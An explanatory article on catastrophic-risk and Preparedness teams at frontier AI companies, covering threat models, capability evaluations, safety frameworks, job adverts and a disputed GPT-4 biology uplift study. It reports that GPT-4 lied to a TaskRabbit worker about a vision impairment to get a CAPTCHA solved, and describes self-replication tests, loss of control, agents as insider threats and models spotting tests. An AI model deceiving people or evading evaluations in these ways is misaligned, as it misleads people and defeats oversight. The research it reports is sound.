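# Catastrophic-risk teams and national-security threat researchers inside frontier AI companies

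## What a catastrophic-risk team does

A catastrophic-risk team at an AI company judges whether the company's models could contribute to mass casualties, very large economic damage or a loss of human control. Companies with such teams, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by what a model can do, not by a fixed size or amount of computing power, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model.

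### The harms on the list

Four dangers recur in the companies' published policies. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The more immediate fear is that a model will coach someone who could not otherwise have made a known weapon, and the more distant one is that it will help experts design something new. OpenAI prioritizes biology over chemistry in its testing because the worst biological attack would be more severe. OpenAI argues in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document from May 2026, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is very hard to get anyway.

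Cyberattack is the second danger: a model might find and exploit software flaws automatically, and so let a few people attack on a scale that once took many. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it needs no human villain. The remaining item, AI that speeds up AI research, is less a harm than a way for all the others to arrive early. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company counts its threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automated research is a plausible cause. (OpenAI and Google also list harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, but both call their approach to it exploratory.)

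Companies' definitions of "catastrophic" differ by several orders of magnitude, so two companies can both report a low catastrophic risk and mean quite different things. OpenAI's compliance document counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses for its own purposes, sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses the term for existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

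### Who does the work

Most technical staff at a frontier company do not do this work. Capability researchers improve what models can do, and alignment researchers study how to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. OpenAI (2023), in a statement for that autumn's UK AI Safety Summit, assigned alignment to its Superalignment team and catastrophic misuse to its Preparedness team. Superalignment was to work out how people could supervise AI much smarter than themselves. Even a perfectly obedient model would concern Preparedness, because someone could use it to cause catastrophic harm.

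National-security threat researchers on a catastrophic-risk team know about weapons, adversaries or attacks, and they decide what to test and what the results mean. In an undated vacancy, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, OpenAI asked for deep experience of threat modelling, risk analysis or "adversarial thinking", and gave security and national security as examples of fields where a candidate might have gained it. Research engineers build and run the tests, along with the tools and practice environments that the tests need. The work also goes beyond testing. In another vacancy, *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, OpenAI describes the team's work as measurement, mitigation and coordination.

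Threat-intelligence investigators and policy staff do related work. The investigators look for real adversaries and actual misuse, while the risk team mostly studies what a model could do. OpenAI's job advert for a *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes people who identify and disrupt adversaries trying to break into the company or misuse its models. Policy staff help write the company's public rules and deal with governments.

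### From threat model to release decision

Those public rules usually take the form of a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required protections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also compares 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of the chip maker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver. OpenAI's framework is a convenient guide to the steps. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach when it published the compliance document. To illustrate, suppose a company has trained a new model, and some of its staff fear that extortion gangs will use it against hospitals.

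The work starts with a threat model, a written account of who could cause a harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI model would help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's method, which combines actors, attack pathways, capability bottlenecks and types of harm. The same developer promises a compelling case that it has not overlooked any threat model carrying substantial risk, though it is hard to prove that such a list is complete.

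At the invented company, a threat researcher who used to investigate such gangs writes the account. Four or five people with ordinary technical skills need to get into a hospital's network, spread through it and lock the records. Spreading takes a skilled intruder, and few gangs can find one, so each gang manages only a handful of attacks a year. A model that did the intruder's job could let the same gang attack hundreds of hospitals in a week. OpenAI would ask whether this danger is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Hospitals already suffer ransom attacks, so the researcher bases the argument on the jump in scale and the resulting deaths.

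A research engineer then turns the account into a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specific harmful task. She builds twenty isolated practice networks that resemble a hospital's and has the model attempt the bottleneck in each. Like OpenAI, she tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined gang might find a way around refusals. The model succeeds in 13 of the 20 networks.

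That score is easy to recompute for every new version, but it is only a proxy, so the team also measures uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already have. Thirty junior technicians attempt the same task, 15 with the model and 15 without it. Nine of those with the model succeed, against two of those without. OpenAI similarly divides its tests into automated "scalable evaluations" and slower "deep dives", and treats any single result as a lower bound because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

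The team judges results such as the 13 networks and nine technicians against a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protections. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and safeguards are required even during development. For cyberattacks, the High level includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

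At the invented company, policy staff and the team's leaders set the threshold a year earlier, choosing ten networks out of twenty as the warning mark. The model's result of thirteen is above that mark, but the practice networks lacked the human defenders that real hospitals have. The threat researcher and the engineer explain both readings in a report, and a panel of senior staff decides to treat the model as over the threshold.

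AI companies have also leaned toward caution. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results did not prove that the models could help. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can show that a model falls short of a threshold but not that it has reached one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones, in case a model reaches a real threshold before the next full assessment.

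Safeguards are measures that stop or limit misuse. OpenAI groups the possible arguments for them into three types: users cannot get the harmful help, monitors catch those who do before the damage is too great, or only trustworthy people have access. The invented company tries all three. Alignment researchers train the model to refuse harmful requests, engineers build a filter that checks both users' requests and the model's answers, threat-intelligence investigators look into the accounts that the filter flags, and hospital security teams can apply for fuller access. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief with a copy could remove the protections.

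The next step is red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its adversary. Hired attackers get useful help from the protected model in six of 50 attempts before repairs and in one of 50 afterward.

No test can show whether one in 50 is good enough, and the catastrophic-risk team does not decide whether it is. At OpenAI, the evidence goes to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and a board committee can have the decision reversed. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group's participation, so the experts' influence depends a good deal on whether leaders want to listen. At the invented company, the panel recommends giving hospital security teams the model a month before anyone else, and the chief executive agrees to two weeks.

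OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that it announces the change and that it stays more protective than the rival. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument depends on a judgement about other companies, which weapons expertise does not provide.

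### Why the companies went outside for expertise

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 shows why machine-learning staff could not do all this by themselves. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, began recruiting outside specialists to attack it that month, and released it in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, more than 50 specialists took part, from fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, 50 people would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000.

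The weapons specialists put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was not enough on its own to produce a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory equipment, but that it would be most useful to people without scientific training. Many of its answers were vague or wrong, and the wrong ones often looked persuasive. This is the strongest reason for hiring specialists, because an engineer who knows no weapons chemistry cannot tell a dangerous answer from a persuasive wrong one. The engineer also would not know which missing piece of knowledge holds an attacker back.

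Cybersecurity contractors found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but did badly at exploiting them. It wrote convincing deceptive emails when given background on the target. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective. In one task, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

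OpenAI used the specialists' findings to train refusals into the released version. It also acknowledged gaps in the testing. The weapons testers assessed what the model could do, but not how likely anyone was to try. Most participants had university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries. The Alignment Research Center did not have access to the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggested in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) that OpenAI's announcement may have been the first of its kind to cite NATO's definition of the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction.

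Four months later the US government asked the whole industry for the same thing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments in July 2023, according to the privacy advocacy group EPIC's notice *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more companies followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

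The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out commitments by AI companies to red-team their models before major public releases, using both internal teams and independent outside experts. The companies promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and models' ability to control physical systems or copy themselves. They also agreed to publish their safety evaluations and share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. They included no penalty for breaking them and no rule for what a company should do if a test went badly.

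The companies began writing that rule themselves within months. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In October, OpenAI announced that it was drafting its own framework and setting up a dedicated team, Preparedness, to run the work. It had also put out an open call for outside specialists to join a red-teaming network.

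## OpenAI's first vacancies: a threat researcher and a research engineer

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, days before the UK AI Safety Summit, and put Aleksander Madry in charge. Madry was a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he directed a centre for deployable machine learning. According to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Forms Team To Study 'Catastrophic' AI Risks, Including Nuclear Threats*, his LinkedIn page listed him as joining OpenAI in May as "head of Preparedness". If that was his title from the start, OpenAI had been planning the team for at least five months, but he could have added the title later.

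OpenAI asked the team to track four dangers: individualized persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model that copies itself and adjusts to new conditions. TechCrunch's reporter thought the CBRN threats were more "far-fetched" than the rest. OpenAI also wanted to know how attackers might use a model if they stole its weights.

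Carter, in *ChatGPT Creator Forms Team to Tackle AI's "Catastrophic Risks"*, reported that the new team had two open jobs, for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer. Both adverts survive as reposts on a job board, and no archived OpenAI original has turned up. The reposts are probably faithful, because Carter's summary of the duties matches them and Rise Careers' *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, a copy of the engineer's advert from August 2024, has almost the same wording. The adverts are better evidence of whom OpenAI wanted than of whom it hired or what those people did.

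### The two adverts

OpenAI's advert for a *National Security Threat Researcher* lists three duties: using expert knowledge to build the company's understanding of national-security risks from AI, designing and continually refining evaluations of those risks, and helping to develop the company's risk management and "best practice" guidelines for safety evaluations.

OpenAI expected candidates to have "hands-on experience with national security threat prevention, preferably in cybersecurity". Taken literally, that rules out even a longtime scholar of terrorism who had never worked to prevent it. Candidates also needed a deep interest in the foundations of AI safety, familiarity with software engineering, a "red-teaming mindset" and the ability to carry a project from start to finish quickly. Experience of machine-learning engineering, an understanding of AI's effects on society and good communication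 skills were welcome but optional. OpenAI did not mention a degree, a number of years' experience or a security clearance.

The preference for cybersecurity is a little surprising, since OpenAI also listed CBRN expertise among the backgrounds it welcomed, and weapons specialists had contributed a great deal to its testing of GPT-4. One likely reason is that cybersecurity specialists can usually program, and a cyber evaluation can run entirely on computers, whereas a biological one eventually raises questions about laboratories.

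The salary was $200,000 to $370,000 a year, plus equity. Preparedness reported directly to the chief technology officer, so there was presumably one executive between Madry and the chief executive.

OpenAI offered the research engineer the same salary and reporting line. According to *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, the engineer would identify emerging safety risks and new ways of studying them, build and continually refine evaluations, create systems to run them at scale, and contribute to the same guidelines. Candidates had to know about short-term and long-term AI safety risks and have experience in machine-learning research engineering, monitoring machine-learning systems, building applications on language models, or another relevant technical field. First-hand experience of red teaming was a bonus.

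OpenAI required the threat researcher to have experience of real threats and treated machine-learning experience as an extra. For the engineer, it did roughly the reverse. The threat researcher would "design" evaluations that the engineer would "build". In the ransomware example above, the threat researcher knew that gangs struggle to spread through a hospital's network, and the engineer made twenty networks to test a model's ability to do so.

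OpenAI told applicants for both jobs that they would own "individual threads" of the work from end to end, rather than one person writing specifications for the other. The threat researcher therefore needed to know enough about software to see whether a test measured the right thing, and the engineer needed to be suspicious enough to notice when a model could pass the test in a way unrelated to what it was meant to measure.

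By August 2024, the engineer's job was open only to "US persons", a legal category that covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. According to the Rise Careers copy, this was because the work might involve technical data under US export controls, including the rules on arms. The engineer could therefore encounter sensitive weapons information, although the job required no weapons background.

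### How the work differs from alignment and capability research

OpenAI was also hiring for its Superalignment team, which it had set up earlier in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* quotes the company calling the team's task "fundamentally a machine learning problem". OpenAI therefore wanted excellent machine-learning experts, even if they had never worked on alignment. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI is hiring for new Superalignment team* (2023) shows that it was advertising for research engineers, research scientists and research managers that December.

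The duties in OpenAI's job posting *Research Engineer, Superalignment* included running machine-learning experiments, working out which changes were real improvements, and measuring whether AI-assisted feedback helped people supervise a model. The team also planned to train deliberately deceptive models and check whether its methods caught them.

The best guide for capability research is the opening of OpenAI's *Research Engineer* (2023), a general job advert from May 2023. Applicants would build AI systems that could "perform previously impossible tasks or achieve unprecedented levels of performance". They needed strong programming skills and experience with large distributed systems, while thoughtfulness about AI's impact was "nice to have". The advert covered every team at the company, including alignment, so it does not describe capability work alone. It also described measuring the technology's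 risks as the work of a Policy Research team, five months before OpenAI announced Preparedness.

OpenAI did not define success in any of the four adverts, but the duties imply a standard for each job.

| | Threat researcher | Research engineer, Preparedness | Research engineer, Superalignment | Research engineer, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | Which national-security harms could a model make easier, and for whom? | How can the company measure those harms, and go on measuring them as models change? | How can people make an AI much smarter than themselves follow human intent, and tell if it does not? | How can a model do what no model has done before? |
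| **Evidence produced** | Accounts of the risks, and designs for evaluations | Working evaluations, their results, and systems that run them at scale | Experiments on supervising, understanding and stress-testing models | New systems and measured gains in performance |
| **Background sought** | Hands-on threat prevention, preferably cyber; some software engineering | Machine-learning engineering or a related technical field; knowledge of AI safety risks | Experience implementing machine-learning algorithms; curiosity about alignment | Strong programming; large distributed systems |
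| **What counts as success** | OpenAI recognizes a serious danger in time, or has good grounds for ruling it out | Reliable results are ready whenever a model changes | A method still works when people can no longer check the model's answers themselves | The model outperforms earlier ones |
| **Salary in 2023** | $200,000–$370,000 | $200,000–$370,000 | $245,000–$450,000 | $200,000–$370,000 |

Suppose a new model is much better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software. A capability researcher would count that as a success. An alignment researcher wants to know whether the model will use the skill only as its users intend. The Preparedness engineer has to measure how good the model is, with a test that will also work on the next model. The threat researcher asks whether the difficulty of finding flaws was holding attackers back.

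OpenAI had to settle that last question within weeks of announcing the team. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI (2023) left the discovery of flaws out of its lowest level of cyber risk, arguing that the harm comes mostly from turning a flaw into a working attack and using it on a target. That is a claim about how attackers operate, which OpenAI could not have learned from testing the model.

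Judging by the salaries, OpenAI seems to have valued threat expertise about as highly as general research engineering. Superalignment paid about 22% more at both ends of the range, perhaps because it was competing with other laboratories for a small number of machine-learning researchers.

The jobs overlapped more than the table suggests. To find out the worst that a model could do, OpenAI planned to test versions that had no safeguards and had been trained for a particular kind of misuse. A Preparedness engineer would therefore spend some time making a model better at something dangerous, which is capability research on a small scale and for a different purpose. OpenAI told applicants for both risk jobs that it wanted people who could "push the boundaries of our frontier models", wording that would also fit an advert for a capability job.

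The border with alignment was even less clear. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk that December, Madry (2023) divided safety work among three teams. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment with "bad AIs doing bad things to people", and Preparedness with "bad people doing bad things with AI". These descriptions give Safety Systems and Preparedness almost the same job. Madry explained that Preparedness would study how the powers of bad actors changed over time and how to contain them. A Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lays Out Plan For Dealing With Dangers of AI* made a similar distinction, with Safety Systems working on existing problems such as racist bias.

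Madry's formula also does not cover a model that copies itself without anyone's help, although that was on his team's list from the first day. OpenAI's framework connected this concern to misuse by noting that bad actors could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse that is hard to shut down. Under the framework, before continuing with a model at the highest level of risk, OpenAI would also need "dependable evidence" that the model would not start such dangerous tasks unless someone told it to. Preparedness could not check this condition by itself, because producing that evidence is alignment research.

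### Who evaluates, who advises and who decides

Madry described the team's aims to US senators on December 6, 2023, at one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Madry (2023) said that OpenAI wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and "data-driven predictions", develop protections before it needed them, and weigh benefits along with risks. In his talk, he said that there was "not that much science in this space yet" and that a team that declares a risk not yet real should have a very good basis for doing so.

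OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework (Beta) on December 18. In October it had planned to call its policy a Risk-Informed Development Policy. The framework had four categories of risk (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy) and four levels in each: low, medium, high and critical. For CBRN, a model at the low level was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A medium model would meaningfully help existing experts create a known threat. At the high level, someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, could get that far. At the critical level, anyone could. (Help with new kinds of threat also counted as high or critical.)

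Anyone placing a model on this scale has to know what an expert and a first-year student can each do without it. OpenAI said that separate categories would let it use "domain-specific talent" to develop the tests for each category, which is the argument for hiring threat researchers. It also called its current levels "speculative".

Each model would get two scores per category, one without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI could release a model only if all its scores with safeguards were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower. For example, OpenAI could release a model that scored high for cyber risk without safeguards and medium with them, but would have to protect its weights as those of a high-risk model.

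The Safety Advisory Group advised, the chief executive decided and the board could reverse the decision, much as under OpenAI's later framework. The Preparedness team was to evaluate models before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled, and send a monthly report to the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board.

This meant Preparedness could do a lot to inform OpenAI's leaders but had very little influence over what they did. The team could ask for an urgent review if a severe risk developed quickly, but neither it nor the advisory group could block a release. OpenAI wanted the group to recommend measures that were as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and described a pause as a last resort that might be necessary.

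That left the board as the only body that could overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman. A Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore noted that the board had just been overhauled after ousting him. Altman was back in charge by the time the framework came out. It was unclear whether the new directors would reverse one of his decisions based on a monthly report.

When the jobs appeared, an OpenAI employee posting as leopold on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI, called Preparedness potentially one of the company's most important teams and urged readers to apply. The first commenter asked whether senior management would listen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. If not, the commenter wrote, the team could turn out to be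 "safety-washing". Another commenter thought this didn't matter because rivals would carry on anyway. The first commenter answered that a public halt by OpenAI would put heavy pressure on other companies to follow.

The employee does not appear to have replied. The framework gave a partial answer two months later by putting in writing the conditions under which OpenAI would stop developing a model. But the people who would decide whether a model met those conditions still had the most to lose from stopping.

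At Madry's talk, an audience member objected that an advisory group made up entirely of OpenAI staff had an obvious selection bias. Madry agreed that people with similar experiences fall into groupthink, and said OpenAI was helping to build a community of outside red teamers and auditors. The framework promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the scores. The advisory group would decide how often, and OpenAI's leaders and board could request further audits, so the company would control the timetable. OpenAI also planned to hold safety drills at least once a year to practise for an emergency.

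### The Preparedness Challenge

Madry also turned to the public to counter groupthink. Along with the two vacancies, OpenAI launched a competition for ideas about catastrophic misuse, offering up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits to use its models. It said it would look for recruits among the top contenders.

The entry form tested a threat researcher's skill at imagining attacks and a research engineer's skill at designing experiments. According to Carter, entrants had to imagine that they were a malicious actor with unrestricted access to OpenAI's models for text and images, transcription, speech and image generation, and describe the most unusual catastrophic misuse that was still probable. A comment under leopold's post quotes another question, which asked for an ethical and legal experiment to measure how feasible and severe that misuse would be.

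OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of potential damage and clarity. About 70% of entrants stressed that the models could make malicious people more persuasive, and described online radicalization, political polarization and political influence.

That figure is weak evidence of what informed people feared most. The entrants chose to take part, and OpenAI had asked them to imagine having tools that produce speech and pictures, which bring propaganda to mind. It had also asked for something unusual, so anyone who most feared a biological weapon had a reason to write about something else. Still, so much agreement on one danger was useful to a team that had to decide what to study. OpenAI said it was already studying how persuasive AI is.

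The winners looked rather different. OpenAI published nine of the ten, and their titles describe ideas that include setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, causing plane crashes by interfering with radio communications, tampering with patients' medication doses, finding targets for blackmail and scaling up ransom attacks. None of the nine titles mentions political persuasion, biology or nuclear weapons. Judges who reward uniqueness will mark down an idea that most entrants share. Several of the winning ideas depend on knowing how a particular institution fails, such as a hospital, bank or air traffic system, which cybersecurity experience alone would not teach.

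### From one security job to several

By 2026, OpenAI had stopped advertising for an all-round national security threat researcher. None of the 853 open jobs it listed that autumn had that title. OpenAI also split up the research engineer's job. A later advert, *Research Engineer, Preparedness (Biology/CBRN)*, covered a single field. By then the Preparedness team was part of Safety Systems, one of the teams Madry had distinguished it from.

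OpenAI's later Threat Modeler role is the closest to that of the threat researcher. OpenAI wanted the threat modeler to write threat models for every kind of misuse, including biological and cyber, as well as for loss of control, AI that improves itself and other alignment risks. The role required "a strong grasp of AI alignment literature", whereas the 2023 role had required only a deep interest in AI safety. National security became one example of a suitable background, and OpenAI no longer specified hands-on experience of preventing threats.

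The new requirement for alignment knowledge makes sense once the model itself may be the adversary. A researcher who studies extortion gangs can learn from years of real attacks. Nobody has comparable records of an AI escaping its developers' control, so a threat model for that has to draw on experiments and arguments in research papers. But few people know both alignment and threat research well, so the requirement may turn away someone who has spent a career stopping attacks.

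The threat modeler also has to judge how much risk remains once safeguards are in place, and explain to colleagues why and when an expensive protection is needed. Other people build the protections. OpenAI's *Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* vacancy was for a researcher to help design and build a complete set of defences against cyber misuse, covering prevention, monitoring, detection and enforcement. Candidates needed experience of deep learning and of deploying safeguards against abuse at scale. Cybersecurity knowledge was only "nice to have", which reverses the 2023 priorities. The new researcher could rely on threat-modelling colleagues to work out what attackers would do, whereas in 2023 OpenAI wanted one person to do that and design the tests.

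A third vacancy, OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026), arose from OpenAI's fear that AI agents could become a dangerous insider threat as they did more and more of the company's work. The researcher would look for ways in which future agents could compromise OpenAI, design controls that take a long time to put in place, and test them with simulated break-ins. A security specialist from 2023 would recognize most of these methods, though perhaps not the idea of an AI agent as the insider. The job relied heavily on conventional security experience, including detailed knowledge of operating systems and cloud services.

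The Preparedness job closest to alignment research concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* lists work on supervising models more capable than people, finding severe misbehaviour automatically, and deliberately training models to misbehave in order to study them. Superalignment had advertised much the same work in 2023. The researcher may also develop ways to verify that parties to a future AI safety agreement are keeping to it. OpenAI's autumn list has openings on a separate team called RSI, the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, so the company was apparently also recruiting people to pursue it.

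OpenAI's listing for a *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* repeats the original engineer's duties almost word for word, but OpenAI now wanted at least two years' experience in AI safety and four in research engineering. Checking the safeguards had also become a separate job, *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, which involved measuring how often the company's filters let harmful requests through and how often they blocked harmless ones. The term "national security" had moved to another department, Global Affairs, which deals with governments. Its *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* is based in Washington.

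OpenAI's pay shifted in favour of machine-learning skills. In 2023 the threat researcher and the engineer had the same salary range. OpenAI later advertised $325,000 for the threat modeler and $293,000 to $405,000 for the agent-threat researcher, compared with $380,000 to $500,000 for the cyber-risk and self-improvement researchers. The general *Research Engineer* advert, whose description of the work has not changed since 2023, now lists $250,000 to $445,000. In autumn 2026 the cyber-risk and self-improvement jobs were still open, but the threat modeler and agent-threat jobs were no longer listed, possibly because OpenAI had filled them.

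## Testing whether a model helps with biological threats

To use the biological scale in its first framework, OpenAI had to know what experts and students could do without a model. The Preparedness team's first public attempt to find out was *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published six weeks after the framework. The team wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn the company when a model gave people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet did.

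### OpenAI's study of 100 people

Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use only the internet and gave the other 25 access to GPT-4 as well.

Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks and their marking schemes. The tasks covered the five stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so completing all five would not teach a participant how to make any one weapon. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it, because a real attempt would already have failed. An expert with a doctorate in virology graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and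 a second expert checked the grades.

OpenAI's staff prepared a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, ran it on servers that participants could reach only during the experiment, and had a model check the human graders' marks. They also wrote the lessons that Gryphon taught on getting good answers from a language model. Only the vetted experts had the unrestricted version, and they worked at a secure site without their phones while a proctor watched their screens. The students had ordinary GPT-4, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals.

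Contractors therefore did much of the work that OpenAI had described, three months earlier, in its advert for a national security threat researcher.

The graders scored accuracy and completeness on ten-point scales. Accuracy meant including the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students, which OpenAI suspected was partly because models produce more text than people do. GPT-4 did not save participants time or make the tasks feel easier.

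The experts gained more than the students, but they also had a better version of GPT-4, so the result does not show that GPT-4 was more useful to experts. The students had a median age of 25 and more education and experience than OpenAI had expected, so they were not typical undergraduates.

### The dispute over the statistics

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If people's scores typically vary by about two points either way, the averages of two groups of 25 will often differ by half a point even if GPT-4 has no effect. The students' difference of 0.25 is therefore very weak evidence that GPT-4 helped, while the experts' 0.88 is suggestive.

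OpenAI's study used five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, and the resulting 50 comparisons made it harder for any one result to reach statistical significance. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. To guard against this, OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With all 50 included, a result would be significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

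OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure and so made no correction for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based his objection on this footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for studies in which a researcher tries many unrelated comparisons and reports whichever one looks interesting, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether the model made people more accurate. He thought the company had hidden an effect that should have worried it, though probably by accident. He added that failing to find a significant effect does not prove that there is none.

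Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least eight out of ten, against 1 of the 25 without it, which he described as a fourfold difference. But if the same five people would have scored that highly either way, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. On all five tasks, more experts scored at least eight with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually good biologists in one group could have raised that group's results on every task.

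OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, but it had already conceded much of the argument in its paper, noting that standard methods are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas missing a real danger could do far more harm. Marcus seems right about the main point. A test meant as a tripwire works poorly if it goes off only when the evidence is overwhelming, and GPT-4 probably did help the experts a little.

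Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worried instead that even a "mild uplift" in creating a biological threat might be an overstatement, because participants only had to find information, not make anything. OpenAI had been surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. Since bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI thought attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of access to laboratories and the expertise to use them than by a lack of information.

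OpenAI could not tell whether an extra 0.88 points was dangerous without knowing how much it would help an attacker. The company said that much more research was needed on where to set the limit.

### Two decisions made under doubt

Anthropic, which had been testing its models for biological risk since 2023, set a limit when it tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It estimated that the risk would stay acceptable if a model multiplied people's scores by 2.8 or less, and that multiplying them by five or more would add significant risk.

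Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a full plan to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, users of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and users of Opus 4 averaged 63%. The uplift, or ratio to the control group's average, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant made critical errors.

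Opus 4 was under the limit, but Anthropic judged 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger protections. This was sensible because the groups were so small. Anthropic gave the control group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true average was 38%, the uplift from Opus 4 was about 1.7, well under the limit, but if it was 12%, the uplift was more than five, well over the limit.

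A ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. The control group in this trial averaged 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much, and no model could have reached the fivefold mark, however dangerous it was.

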